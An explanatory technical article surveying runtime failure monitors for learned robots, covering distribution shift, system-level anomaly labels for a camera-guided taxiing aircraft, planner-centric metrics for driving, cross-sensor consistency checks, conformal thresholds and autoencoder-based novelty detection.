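# Detecting system-level anomalies and out-of-distribution inputs in learned robot perception and policies

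## Learned robots, runtime monitors and how monitors are scored

A learned robot perceives, decides or moves using models fitted to data rather than hand-written rules. These models tend to work well on inputs that resemble their training data. On other inputs they can be badly wrong, and the robot often keeps operating as normal. A runtime monitor is a program that watches the robot while it operates and raises an alarm when something looks wrong, so that the robot can slow down, stop or call a person. Work on these monitors draws on machine learning, where researchers have long studied out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, and on safety engineering, which studies what evidence justifies letting a machine operate near people.

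### Two ways to build the robot

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, describe two imaginary robots. One is a drone that delivers parcels in a city. In its modular stack, a perception system estimates where the drone is and what surrounds it, a prediction module forecasts what other drones and people will do, a planner chooses a course, and low-level controllers drive the propellers. Engineers can read what passes between modules, such as a list of nearby objects and their positions, so they can check it there. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, similarly divide autonomous systems into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, with learned models in the two middle stages.

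The other robot is an arm that folds clothes and washes dishes in people's homes. Engineers train a single network, the policy, end to end to map the robot's observations to actions. The network produces no intermediate list of objects to inspect, so if the arm reaches for the wrong cup, an onlooker cannot easily tell whether the network mistook the cup or chose a bad motion.

The largest policies of this kind are now vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA starts from a vision-language model, a network trained on large amounts of images and text, and adds a part that generates robot motion. At each step it receives camera images, a written instruction and usually a reading of the robot's pose. VLAs vary considerably in size. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) tests two, π0.5 with 3.6 billion parameters and X-VLA with 0.9 billion.

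*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field has largely settled on flow matching to generate motions. The network starts from random numbers and changes them in small steps into a plausible motion. Different random numbers can lead to different motions from the same picture. An arm might pass an obstacle on the left in one run and on the right in the next, and both can be fine, so variation in a policy's output is not in itself a sign of trouble. Some newer policies, called world-action models, also predict what the cameras will show next.

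Most VLAs output an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions, then execute the beginning of it and plan again. In the experiments of *FailureSpot* (2026), the VLA π0 predicts 50 actions and executes the first 5 before re-planning, while the older-style OpenVLA outputs and executes one action per step. Each action in these experiments is seven numbers for the position, orientation and grip of the hand.

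The policies are still not dependable. In the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) judges that VLAs cover only a small fraction of the behaviours that general use would require. They remain sensitive to the shape and position of objects, to lighting and even to the phrasing of the instruction. Agia expects that designers will be unable to anticipate some of the resulting failures.

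### The closed loop

A robot's output changes its next input, unlike an image classifier's. If the arm nudges a cup, the next picture shows the cup somewhere else. Engineers call this cycle the closed loop. The next plan can correct a small error, but the error can also move the robot into a position that no training example covers, where the next error is likely to be larger.

The loop also makes successive inputs depend on each other. Standard machine-learning theory assumes that test inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and a robot violates that assumption even in normal operation. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a car whose perception model learned from shuffled images of many trips in all weathers. Any particular trip has one kind of weather, so if the model is poor in fog, it will be poor in frame after frame of a foggy trip. The robot's own actions can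 also cause a run of bad inputs. Suppose engineers collect data with a drone that flies slowly and cautiously, train a model of how others react to it, and then let the drone use that model to fly aggressively. The others now react differently, so the model's predictions are wrong.

A hundred consecutive frames from one foggy trip therefore provide much less evidence about a monitor than a hundred independent frames would. This is a good reason to count by rollout, which is one complete attempt at a task, from start to success, failure or timeout.

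### Shifted data and unreliable models

Here, x is a model's input and y is the correct output. Sinha and colleagues distinguish several ways deployment conditions can differ from training conditions.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the relation p(y | x) between input and correct output stays the same. This happens when engineers train the drone's vision model on daytime images and then fly it at night, since a tree looks different in the dark but its correct label is unchanged. Under label shift, the frequencies p(y) of the correct answers change while the appearance p(x | y) of each kind of thing does not. The standard example is a pedestrian detector moved to a country with more pedestrians on the streets. Under concept shift, the underlying process changes. For example, as the drone's actuators wear out, the same command in the same state produces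 a different motion, and a learned model of the drone's dynamics becomes dangerously inaccurate. A monitor that only compares inputs with the training data may find no difference under concept shift, and Sinha and colleagues concede that most methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs or uncertain predictions apply only to covariate shift.

Researchers use these terms in different ways. Hodge and colleagues also use "label shift" for the appearance of a new class of object, and there is no agreed definition of what makes an input OOD.

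All of these terms describe populations of data, but an operator wants to know whether this model can be trusted on the current input. Sinha and colleagues call this functional uncertainty. It can be high even without a distribution shift, because a rare input may have had too few neighbours in a finite training set. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the car's design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the detector may never have learned that sign from the handful of images in the training set. The detector may also miss a sign that is well represented in the data, because the engineers tuned the training for the best overall score. A monitor that checks whether a sign resembles the training images has a fair chance of flagging the Chinese sign but little chance of flagging the well-represented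 one.

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of the model's uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, and more demonstrations would reduce it. The rest is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the task itself, as with the obstacle that the arm can pass on either side.

### Where a monitor attaches

The earliest check a monitor can make is on the input, before the policy acts on it. The monitor can turn each camera image into a list of numbers and measure how far that list is from those of images from training or past successes.

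A monitor can also use the policy's internal features, the numbers that pass between its layers. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on SAFE, which trains a small classifier on these features from rollouts labeled "success" or "failure" and leaves the policy unchanged. Other monitors use the output actions. STAC, one of Agia's monitors, compares successive chunks where they overlap. If one chunk goes left and the next goes right, the overlapping parts disagree, and repeated disagreement raises the score. A policy like OpenVLA, which outputs one action per step, has no overlap to compare.

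The last type of evidence is the observed outcome. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) train a model of how the camera view normally changes after given commands, and their detector compares what the camera then shows with that model. Agia's second monitor uses a general vision-language model to judge, from the video so far and a description of the task, whether the robot is making progress. This evidence is closest to the failure itself, but it is available only after the robot has moved.

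Hodge and colleagues also distinguish detectors built into the model from detectors wrapped around it. A built-in detector saves computation because only one algorithm has to run, but its performance depends on the model it checks. A wrapper provides an independent check, but it requires a second algorithm and often works only with the model it was built for.

### Scoring a monitor

Nearly all of these monitors produce a score at each step and raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) defines the detection time as the first step at which this happens.

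Agia counts a true positive if the monitor raises an alarm at any point in a failed rollout, and a true negative if it raises no alarm during a successful one. The true positive rate is the share of failed rollouts with an alarm, and the true negative rate is the share of successful rollouts without one. The false-alarm rate is one minus the true negative rate, and balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Agia tested STAC on 10 failed and 10 successful rollouts of a real robot pushing a chair under a table. STAC caught 8 of the failures and gave one false alarm, for a true positive rate of 80%, a true negative rate of 90% and a balanced accuracy of 85%. STAC and the video monitor together caught all 10 failures, still with one false alarm. With only 10 rollouts of each kind, a single rollout changes either rate by ten points.

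Averaging the two rates keeps a monitor from scoring well just because failures are rare. If a robot succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

Scores from different papers do not always measure the same thing. Agia's rule credits an alarm even if it comes before anything has gone wrong, perhaps for an unrelated reason. Huang and colleagues credit an alarm only at or after the labelled onset of the failure. *FailureSpot* grades every timestamp separately. *Generative Control as Optimization* (2026) reverses the usual naming, so its "true positive rate" is the share of familiar cases that raise no alarm.

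Detection times are also hard to compare across papers. Agia reports an average of 9.83 seconds for STAC on the chair task. Huang and colleagues count from the onset of the failure and include computing time, which gives a mean delay of 0.98 seconds for their wrist camera. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) measures delay in re-planning steps, so its delays depend on how often the policy plans.

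Timestep-wise accuracy gives more credit for a detected failure when the alarm comes earlier. Römer and colleagues' detector reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.79 on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark of household tasks with altered scenes, cameras and instructions, but a timestep-wise accuracy of only 0.65. This is presumably because some correct alarms came late.

Improving a monitor on one measure can make it worse on another, as an experiment in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) shows. Its detector, FIPER, has one score for observations and one for actions. Requiring both scores to exceed their thresholds before raising an alarm makes false alarms much rarer, and the detector still predicts 91% of failures. If either score is enough, the detector raises alarms sooner and misses fewer failures, which may be preferable when a failure could hurt someone.

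### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction is the usual way to choose the threshold, and the basic method needs no failed rollouts. Huang and colleagues apply it to four surgical tasks. For each task, they record 19 successful rollouts, take the highest score from each, and set the alarm threshold at the highest of these 19 scores.

Now the robot makes a new attempt under the same conditions and succeeds. That makes 20 successful rollouts, and each is equally likely to have the highest peak because nothing distinguishes the new one in advance. The monitor gives a false alarm only if the new rollout's peak exceeds the other 19, which has at most a 1 in 20 chance, or 5%.

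In general, with N successful rollouts and a tolerated false-alarm rate α, one sorts the peaks from lowest to highest and takes the one at rank

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For N = 19 and α = 0.05 the rank is 19, the highest peak. With 39 rollouts it would be 38, the second highest. With 18 the formula asks for a nineteenth peak that does not exist, so a 5% guarantee takes at least 19 successes, and a 1% guarantee takes 99. Ten rollouts, the number Agia used for the chair task, can support nothing better than 1 in 11.

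Huang and colleagues' wrist-camera monitor gave 2 false alarms in 80 new successful rollouts, or 2.5%. Both occurred in the same task, where the rate was 2 in 20. This is compatible with the guaranteed bound of 5%, because a true rate of 5% would produce two or more false alarms in 20 runs about a quarter of the time. The bound applies to each camera separately, so a robot that stops when either of two cameras triggers an alarm could stop in up to 10% of its successful runs.

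This method of setting thresholds limits false alarms but not missed failures. Huang and colleagues set thresholds in the same way for a fixed camera that overlooked the whole workspace. With that camera, the monitor raised no false alarms on the 80 successful runs and detected 46.2% of the failures, compared with 95.6% for the wrist camera. The method also depends on new runs resembling the old ones, and they may not if the lighting or the kitchen changes.

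Many recent detectors use a threshold that varies over the rollout, because scores naturally rise and fall as a task proceeds. In the surgical tests, such a threshold removed the wrist camera's two false alarms but lowered the detection rate to 87.5%.

### Four views of what to watch

The threshold recipe works with any score, good or bad, and researchers disagree about which score to use. Some think a monitor should track whether the whole robot is heading for failure, regardless of errors in its parts. Others would flag unfamiliar inputs, because they think a model shouldn't be trusted on inputs unlike its training data. A third group treats uncertain or inconsistent actions as the sign that the policy can't handle the situation. A fourth would use a second model to judge, from the scene or the progress of the task, whether the robot's behaviour makes sense.

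## The case for defining failure by what the whole system does

Sinha and colleagues use their delivery drone to argue that a monitor should evaluate the whole robot. Suppose the drone's camera network fails to detect an object because nothing like it was in the training images. The drone will probably fly past safely if the object is a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed, but it may crash if the object is a nearby tree. The network makes the same error in both cases, so an operator cannot tell from its uncertainty alone which case is dangerous. The danger depends on the drone's speed, its course and its distance from the object.

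Sinha and colleagues conclude that estimating one model's uncertainty is an important first step, but that engineers also have to work out how an error passes through the planner and the controllers. At high speed, a drone that misses a tree in a single image may already be unable to avoid it, while a slower drone can miss the tree in several images in a row and still avoid it. Sinha and colleagues ask how many consecutive misses will cause a failure, and how a monitor could anticipate this in time. In 2022 they considered the problem largely open.

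False alarms are another reason to define failure by what the whole system does. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a robot that switches to a backup plan when an OOD detector flags its perception. In simulation, the detector occasionally triggered the backup plan when the robot would have stayed safe without it. The design cannot return to normal operation afterwards, so even a needless alarm ends normal operation. The paper concludes by recommending work on monitors that detect only errors with downstream consequences.

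### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, built such a monitor for a simulated aircraft. A Cessna 208B taxis along a runway and has to follow the centreline using a camera on its right wing. A neural network called TaxiNet uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway. A short formula turns these estimates into a steering command.

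Let $p_x$ be the sideways distance from the centreline in metres, $p_y$ the position along the runway, and $\theta$ the heading error in degrees. The speed $v$ is constant at 5 metres per second, and $u$ is the rate of turn. A dot means "rate of change of". The aircraft then moves according to

$$\dot p_x = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot p_y = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = u$$

and the control law is

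$$u = \tan(-0.74\,\hat p_x - 0.44\,\hat\theta)$$

where the hats mark TaxiNet's estimates. If TaxiNet places the aircraft to the right of the centreline, the formula turns it left. The aircraft fails when $|p_x| \ge B$, where $B$ marks the edge of the runway.

To find out which images lead to failure, Gupta and colleagues compute a backward reachable tube. This is the set of all starting states from which the aircraft, steered by this network and this formula, leaves the runway within a given time. Let $l(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the nearest failure state, counted as negative once the aircraft is off the runway, and let $\zeta_x(\tau)$ be the state $\tau$ seconds after starting at $x$. The value

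$$V(x) = \min_{0 \le \tau \le T} l(\zeta_x(\tau))$$

is the closest the aircraft comes to leaving the runway in the next $T$ seconds. The tube contains every state with $V(x) \le 0$.

No equation describes what the camera will show at a given position, so Gupta and colleagues sampled it. They used a grid of about 1.03 million states, with 101 values each for sideways position, position along the runway and heading. The flight simulator X-Plane rendered the camera image at each state, and TaxiNet and the control law turned the image into a rate of turn. A numerical solver then computed which states lead the aircraft off the runway within 8 seconds.

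They did this for 12 conditions, combining three runways, two times of day (9 am and 9 pm) and two kinds of sky (clear and overcast). Each condition needs its own tube because the same position looks different at night, which makes TaxiNet steer differently. They then drew 20,000 random states per condition and rendered an image for each, which gave 240,000 training images. They labeled each image automatically, as "anomaly" if its state was inside the tube and "safe" otherwise.

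Gupta and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on these labels in about an hour, using one graphics card. During operation, the classifier receives only the current camera image, not the aircraft's true position or any tube.

They tested the classifier at 5 pm, a time absent from the training set, at the three training airports and two new ones, San Francisco and Newark. Recall, here the true positive rate over images, ranged from 90.3% to 97.4%, and accuracy ranged from 89.7% to 98.2%. The paper does not give a false-alarm rate, but accuracy is a weighted average of the true positive and true negative rates. Under one of the two skies at San Francisco, accuracy was 89.7% and recall was 90.3%, so the true negative rate was below 89.7% and more than one in ten safe images raised an alarm.

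These results also count images from randomly chosen states, so an operator cannot tell from them what share of complete taxi runs would get an alarm in time.

Many of the flagged images show the aircraft close to the edge of the runway, as expected, since most states near the edge lie inside the training tubes. The classifier also picked up less obvious patterns. It correctly treats one view near the edge as an anomaly by day but as safe at night, when the runway lights help TaxiNet locate the aircraft. It also flags images with painted markings that TaxiNet mistakes for the centreline, a problem that earlier researchers found only by going through the failures themselves.

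### Large errors without failure and small errors with it

An alternative is to label an image as an anomaly when TaxiNet's prediction error exceeds a threshold. Gupta and colleagues compared these labels with the tube and picked two starting points where they disagree. At one, the error exceeds the threshold but the aircraft stays on the runway, while at the other, the error is below the threshold but the aircraft runs off. Doubling the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 did not solve the problem.

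They also tried an ensemble, a common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. They trained five versions of TaxiNet from different random starting weights and flagged an image when the five predictions varied too much. In one region of the state space, all five networks made similar wrong predictions, so the ensemble missed the failures. Near the middle, their predictions disagreed on images that led to no failure.

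The evidence for both comparisons consists of maps of the state space. Gupta and colleagues say that a detector trained on prediction-error labels had the same faults, but they omit its results and give no recall for the ensemble. The maps show that component-level labels can be wrong in both directions, but not how often this would happen on other robots.

The control law helps to explain the disagreement. Suppose TaxiNet always places the aircraft $b$ metres too far to the right and estimates the heading correctly, so that $\hat p_x = p_x + b$. The aircraft stops moving sideways when $\theta = 0$, and it stops turning when $u = 0$. Near the centreline, these two conditions together require

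$$0.74\,(p_x + b) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad p_x = -b$$

The aircraft therefore settles $b$ metres to the left of the centreline and continues parallel to it, while TaxiNet's estimate is exactly zero.

To check that it really settles there, write $e = p_x + b$ for the distance from the resting position. For small angles, the sine and the tangent are roughly proportional to their arguments, and the equations of motion reduce to

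$$\ddot e + k_2\,\dot e + k_1\,e = 0$$

with $k_1$ and $k_2$ both positive. This is the equation of a damped spring, so $e$ shrinks to zero. A constant error in the heading estimate has a similar effect. It moves the resting position by 0.44/0.74, or about 0.6 metres per degree.

Whether a constant bias causes harm therefore depends on the margin. If the runway's edge is 10 metres from the centreline, a constant error of 2 metres leaves the aircraft off-centre but safe, while one of 12 metres takes it off the runway. A monitor that flags every error above 1 metre would raise an alarm in both cases.

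How long an error lasts also matters. TaxiNet on its own processes 33 images per second, so at 5 metres per second the aircraft travels only about 15 centimetres between images. One bad estimate can start a turn, but if the next estimates are good, the control law begins to undo it. An aircraft half a metre from the edge and pointing straight at it would cross it in a tenth of a second, after about three images. A small error that would be harmless on the centreline can cause a failure there.

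The tube labels also mark an image as an anomaly when the aircraft would leave the runway even with perfect estimates. This can happen when the aircraft is close to the edge and pointing outwards, because the control law cannot turn it in time. The label is right for preventing an accident, but an engineer who wants to repair TaxiNet could waste time on such images.

### The slowing fallback and the missed failures

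Gupta and colleagues connected the classifier to a simple fallback. Each time the classifier flags an image, the fallback reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second. The normal controller takes over again when an image is not flagged. On one test runway, this reduced the failure set from 25.75% of the state space to 18.24%.

That is a useful reduction, but the failure set is still 71% of its original size. One reason may be that the aircraft brakes slowly. With the monitor running, the system processes 25 images per second, so even if the monitor flags every image, the speed falls by only 0.25 metres per second each second. Stopping from 5 metres per second would take 20 seconds, while the original tubes cover only 8. A slower aircraft also takes longer to reach the edge, so if the second calculation used the same 8 seconds, part of the improvement may be failures that were delayed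 rather than prevented. Gupta and colleagues mention an immediate stop and a human operator as other fallbacks, but they did not test them.

The classifier's mistakes cluster near the boundary of the tube. Two nearly identical images can come from states on opposite sides of that boundary, one leading to failure and the other not. Gupta and colleagues suggest using a sequence of recent images, which could at least show which way the aircraft is drifting.

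The classifier was also poor at predicting TaxiNet failures caused by yellow lines, which appear on one of the test runways but none of the training runways. These misses are more worrying than the mistakes at the boundary because a monitor is supposed to help in conditions the engineers did not anticipate.

### Perception and prediction errors that change a car's plan

A self-driving car has far more possible states than an aircraft on an empty runway. Much of the driving research therefore measures whether an error changes the car's plan or the quality of that plan.

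Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, apply this idea to object detectors. Under the usual accuracy scores, missing a parked car far away costs as much as missing a car that brakes directly ahead. Philion and colleagues trained a planner, a network that predicts where a car will drive given a map and the objects around it, on about 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from Boston and Singapore. To score a detector, they run the planner once with the true objects and once with the detected objects. The score, called PKL, is the difference between the two forecasts:

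$$\mathrm{PKL}(A) = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*)\,\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid A(s))\big)$$

$o^*$ is the set of true objects, and $A(s)$ is the set of objects that detector $A$ finds in the sensor data $s$. The planner assigns a probability to each possible position $x$ at each moment $\Delta$ over the next few seconds. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two forecasts are identical and grows as they become more different.

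Philion and colleagues then deleted five vehicles from each scene and varied which five. The benchmark's standard score hardly changed, but PKL gave a larger penalty when the missing vehicles were close or fast. The researchers also ranked the mistakes of MEGVII, then a leading detector. The worst was a false vehicle right in front of the car, which made a truck ahead seem to be reversing, so the planner predicted that the car would stop. In the scene with the best score, MEGVII detected several nonexistent pedestrians, but the plan did not change because the car was waiting at a traffic light.

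When the two scores differed on which errors were more dangerous, people recruited online agreed with PKL 79% of the time, over 75 scenes and 730 responses. Some of their comments suggest they misunderstood the task, for example by assuming the car had hit something. Agreement with people's judgement is also only indirect evidence about crashes.

PKL also inherits the planner's weaknesses. The planner's most likely position was on average 1.27 metres from the true one, and the derivation assumes that other road users do not react to the car during the forecast. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out that all metrics of this type depend on the planner, so engineers should compare only scores from the same planner. Because PKL requires the true objects, it can rank detectors after a drive but not raise an alarm during it.

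*Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) describes three driving scenes in which the module that predicts what other people will do is wrong. In one, it predicts that parked cars will turn, and the error has no effect. In another, it predicts that a stopped truck will move off, and the robot car changes lanes and collides. In the third, it predicts that nearby cars will change lanes, and the robot car drives inefficiently.

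To separate these cases, they use regret. After the drive, they take what the other road users actually did, $\hat h$, and compare the reward $R$ of the best action the robot could have taken with the reward of the action $\hat a$ that it did take:

$$\mathrm{Reg} = \max_a R(a, \hat h) - R(\hat a, \hat h)$$

This runs into trouble when scenes differ. In one comparison, the collision near the stopped truck had a regret of 11.4, while an aggressive swerve at an intersection had 11.7, although Nakamura and colleagues consider the truck scene the worse decision. Some planners also have no reward function at all. They therefore replace the reward with the probability that the planner would choose the action if it knew what the others were going to do. For planners with a reward function, this is

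$$P(a) = \frac{\exp R(a, \hat h)}{\sum_{a'} \exp R(a', \hat h)}$$

Regret now lies between 0 and 1. The truck scene scores 0.56 and the intersection 0.34, which is the order they wanted.

Under the new score, a reward gap of 11.4 makes the action taken about 90,000 times less likely than the best one. Its probability is practically zero, so the regret is practically equal to the probability of the best action. The truck scene scores higher because one action was clearly better than the others. A collision the car could have avoided in ten equally good ways would therefore score at most 0.1, which seems wrong for a measure of how bad a decision was. The problem was small in the simulations, where the old and new versions of regret selected 95% of the same scenes.

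Those simulations consisted of 96 driving scenes of 20 seconds each. Nakamura and colleagues selected the 20 scenes with the highest regret and the 20 with the largest average distance between predicted and actual paths. The two sets overlapped by only 35%. One scene had a large prediction error mainly because the module kept predicting that a faraway vehicle would change lanes.

Retraining gives better evidence than a low overlap, which only proves that the two measures differ. Nakamura and colleagues retrained the prediction module on different sets of scenes and tested it on scenes it had not seen. The original module had a collision cost of 10.8 on the high-regret test scenes. Retraining on 20 random scenes lowered this to 7.2, and retraining on the 20 scenes with the highest regret lowered it to 3.8, a cut of 65%. Training on all 76 available scenes lowered it to 1.2, less than a third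 of the cost after high-regret retraining. Nakamura and colleagues still call the high-regret result competitive with training on everything, and they give the size of the high-regret set as 23% of the deployment data. The test included only three high-regret scenes, so these numbers could easily change with a larger set.

They also tested regret on a small wheeled robot near a walking person. Regret was 0.31 when a wrong prediction led to a collision, and below 0.1 when the prediction was right or the error made no difference.

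Regret depends on records of what everyone did, so errors in tracking the other vehicles could corrupt it. Judging outcomes also does not by itself protect against distribution shift. Nakamura and colleagues tested an older metric from Farid and colleagues that compares the reward a robot receives with the reward it predicted. The metric flagged every scene, probably because the prediction module had learned from real traffic and predicted the simulated drivers poorly.

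### Checking perception modules against each other

A car on the road has no record of which objects are actually there, but it usually has several sensors that should agree. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) monitor perception by checking this agreement. They also call their work system-level, but they use the term for the whole perception system rather than the outcome of the drive.

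They tested it in simulation on Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. Apollo makes separate lists of obstacles from lidar (a laser scanner), a camera and radar, then fuses them into a fourth list. These four lists form six pairs. For each pair, three tests check whether the lists contain the same number of obstacles, whether matched obstacles are within 2.5 metres of each other, and whether they have the same class, such as "car" or "bicycle". This gives 18 tests in total.

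A failed test means only that at least one of the two lists is wrong or that the test gave a false alarm. Antonante and colleagues therefore record the tests and possible faults in a "diagnostic graph", which links each test to the faults it could detect. One of their algorithms then searches for the smallest set of faults that explains the results. For example, if every test involving the camera fails and all the others pass, a camera fault is the simplest explanation. Tests can also compare successive moments, because an obstacle should not vanish while still in view.

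The calculation typically takes less than 5 milliseconds. In the simulated scenarios, the monitors gave enough warning to stop the car before an accident.

The main weakness is that modules can share an error. If the camera and the lidar both miss the same pedestrian, their lists agree and the test passes. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), an earlier version of the method, already identified agreement between faulty modules as the main difficulty. Antonante and colleagues can guarantee a correct diagnosis only under certain assumptions about the tests, and only if fewer than half of the possible faults are present at once.

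Their probabilistic model does not capture this weakness well. It assigns each test a probability of detecting each fault and treats the detections as independent. Suppose a test detects either fault with a probability of 90% and has a 5% false-alarm probability for each. With one fault present, the test passes by mistake 9.5% of the time (0.1 × 0.95). With both present, the modeled probability of a mistaken pass falls to 1% (0.1 × 0.1). But if both sensors have missed the same pedestrian, the test will almost certainly pass. Engineers can reduce the risk by using sensors that work on different physical principles and by training their models on different data.

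### From a detected error to an unsafe plan

Consistency tests find errors but don't measure how dangerous they are. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) adds that measurement. When a perception monitor detects an error, the method constructs a plausible alternative scene, for example by adding a car that perception missed. It then compares the risk of the current plan in the perceived scene and the alternative. A slight error on the vehicle's path may add much more risk than a gross error far from it. On the driving dataset nuPlan, the method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was twice that of the best baseline.

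Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) write in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* that the calculation is too slow for a moving car. They trained a network called SPARQ to approximate this kind of calculation. SPARQ receives the scene as the car perceives it, the planned motion, and the position and velocity of an object that the car may have missed. It then classifies the plan as safe, risky or safety-critical. If the plan is unsafe, SPARQ checks a batch of alternatives and can recommend a safe one.

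To make the training data, Chakraborty and colleagues took recorded scenes from Las Vegas and removed a road user from the version given to SPARQ. A separate program, which was given the missing road user's data, scored the plan against a ranked list of rules with collision avoidance at the top. They generated about 1.5 million such examples.

On new scenes, SPARQ's accuracy and recall were both about 90%, and it ran 42 times per second. A more cautious method rejects any plan that goes anywhere the missed road user could reach. It ran 100 times per second, but its accuracy was only 75%.

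The 90% figure applies only if something else has already found the error. In these tests, SPARQ received the state of the missing road user as an input. On a real car, a component-level monitor would have to supply it, and if the camera and lidar had both missed the same pedestrian, SPARQ might receive no warning. The tests also used recorded scenes to grade plans, so they do not measure how many collisions a car using SPARQ would avoid.

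*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) continues in the same direction with a monitor that learns fuzzy rules, which are if-then rules whose conditions can be partly true, to recognise hazardous perception errors. The paper evaluates both the safety that the monitor adds and the availability that the car loses through unnecessary interventions. It assumes that a separate monitor reports when the car has left the conditions it was designed for.

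*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) corrects the perception output instead of only raising an alarm. In its experiment in the driving simulator CARLA, the car completed all 54 scenarios safely with perfect perception, but only 9 with learned perception and the same controllers. It crashed or left its lane in the other 45. Perception therefore accounts for all 45 failures, whereas the taxiing labels can also include states in which no estimate could have prevented failure.

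The correction module made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe (73%) and made none of the 9 safe ones unsafe. It uses a map built from data that links each perception output to the set of true states that could have produced it. In the 12 scenarios that stayed unsafe, the true state fell outside that set at some point, so the method's safety guarantee no longer applied.

### What this approach requires

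A monitor based on outcomes needs a definition of failure. This is easy for the taxiing aircraft, because failure can be defined as crossing the runway's edge. A household robot might break a plate, leave it dirty or put it in the wrong cupboard, and somebody has to decide which of these should trigger an alarm. Even in driving, the boundaries can be somewhat arbitrary. Chakraborty and colleagues chose the score thresholds between "safe", "risky" and "safety-critical" from the distribution of scores in their data.

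Tube labels also require a simulator that reproduces the mistakes the robot's perception will make in the real world. Gupta and colleagues did their training and testing in X-Plane and left a wide range of real-world tests for later. If a simulator lacks the lighting or markings that cause the network's errors, the tubes will not include the resulting failures.

The method also needs a model of how the robot moves, and the amount of computation rises steeply with the number of variables. The aircraft has three, and a grid with 101 values for each requires about a million images per condition. TaxiNet processes 33 images per second, so this takes almost nine hours. Six variables would require about a trillion images, and the same computer would need roughly a thousand years. Some approximate methods avoid the grid, but an arm that folds clothes would still need a model of how cloth moves,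 which is much harder to write down than the motion of an aircraft at constant speed.

The labels are also specific to one controller. In a preliminary experiment, Gupta and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on the images that led to failure, and the aircraft then stayed on the runway from a starting point where it had previously run off. The original label for an image from that point is now wrong, so the engineers would have to recompute the tube and retrain the monitor after a substantial update.

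These drawbacks are easiest to accept for a vehicle with a clear safety boundary and a good simulator. Even then, a monitor trained on known failures can miss new ones, as happened with the yellow lines. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their regret score may also be inaccurate in situations far outside the planner's training data, and they suggest combining it with a detector for highly unfamiliar inputs.

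## The case for flagging unfamiliar inputs

To flag the yellow-line failures that Gupta and colleagues' taxiing monitor missed, an OOD detector would have needed only to detect that the images differed from the training images, without having seen an example of such a failure. The images did differ, at least in a small part of the frame.

### Early monitors that rebuilt the camera image

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, gave a camera-guided robot a neural network for fast navigation and a cautious behaviour to fall back on. The robot used an autoencoder to switch between them. This is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. An autoencoder trained only on familiar images tends to rebuild those well and others badly, so a poor copy suggests an unfamiliar scene. The robot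 travelled 50% faster in familiar surroundings than it did under the cautious behaviour alone. When its surroundings were new, it slowed down and gathered more training images so that it could improve there too.

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, brought the idea to simulated cars with a monitor called SelfOracle. They trained three networks to steer from camera images, and they trained autoencoders on laps driven in the same normal conditions. For an image $x$ with width $W$, height $H$ and $C$ colour channels, and its rebuilt copy $x'$, the reconstruction error is the average squared difference over all pixels:

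$$e = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\big(x_{ijc} - x'_{ijc}\big)^2$$

They set the threshold by fitting a gamma distribution, a standard curve for positive quantities, to the errors on normal driving and finding the value that only a chosen share of errors should exceed. One of their fits has an average error of about 0.038 and a 1% threshold of about 0.065. The monitor compares the average of the most recent errors with the threshold, so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm.

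The test consisted of 72 simulations. Each steering network drove each of three tracks in normal conditions and in seven changed ones, with a day-night cycle, rain, snow or fog, alone or combined. SelfOracle predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead. Its false-alarm rate of 1% applies only to normal conditions. When the DAVE-2 network drove in the changed conditions, one of the better autoencoders used a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. It flagged 149 stretches of driving that led to trouble and 304 that did not, so about two in three alarms were false.

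SelfOracle has no access to the network that steers the car. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls this the main criticism of the method, since the autoencoder and the driving network share only their training images. The autoencoder may reconstruct a rainy scene poorly even though the driving network can handle it, or accurately reconstruct a scene that the driving network can't handle.

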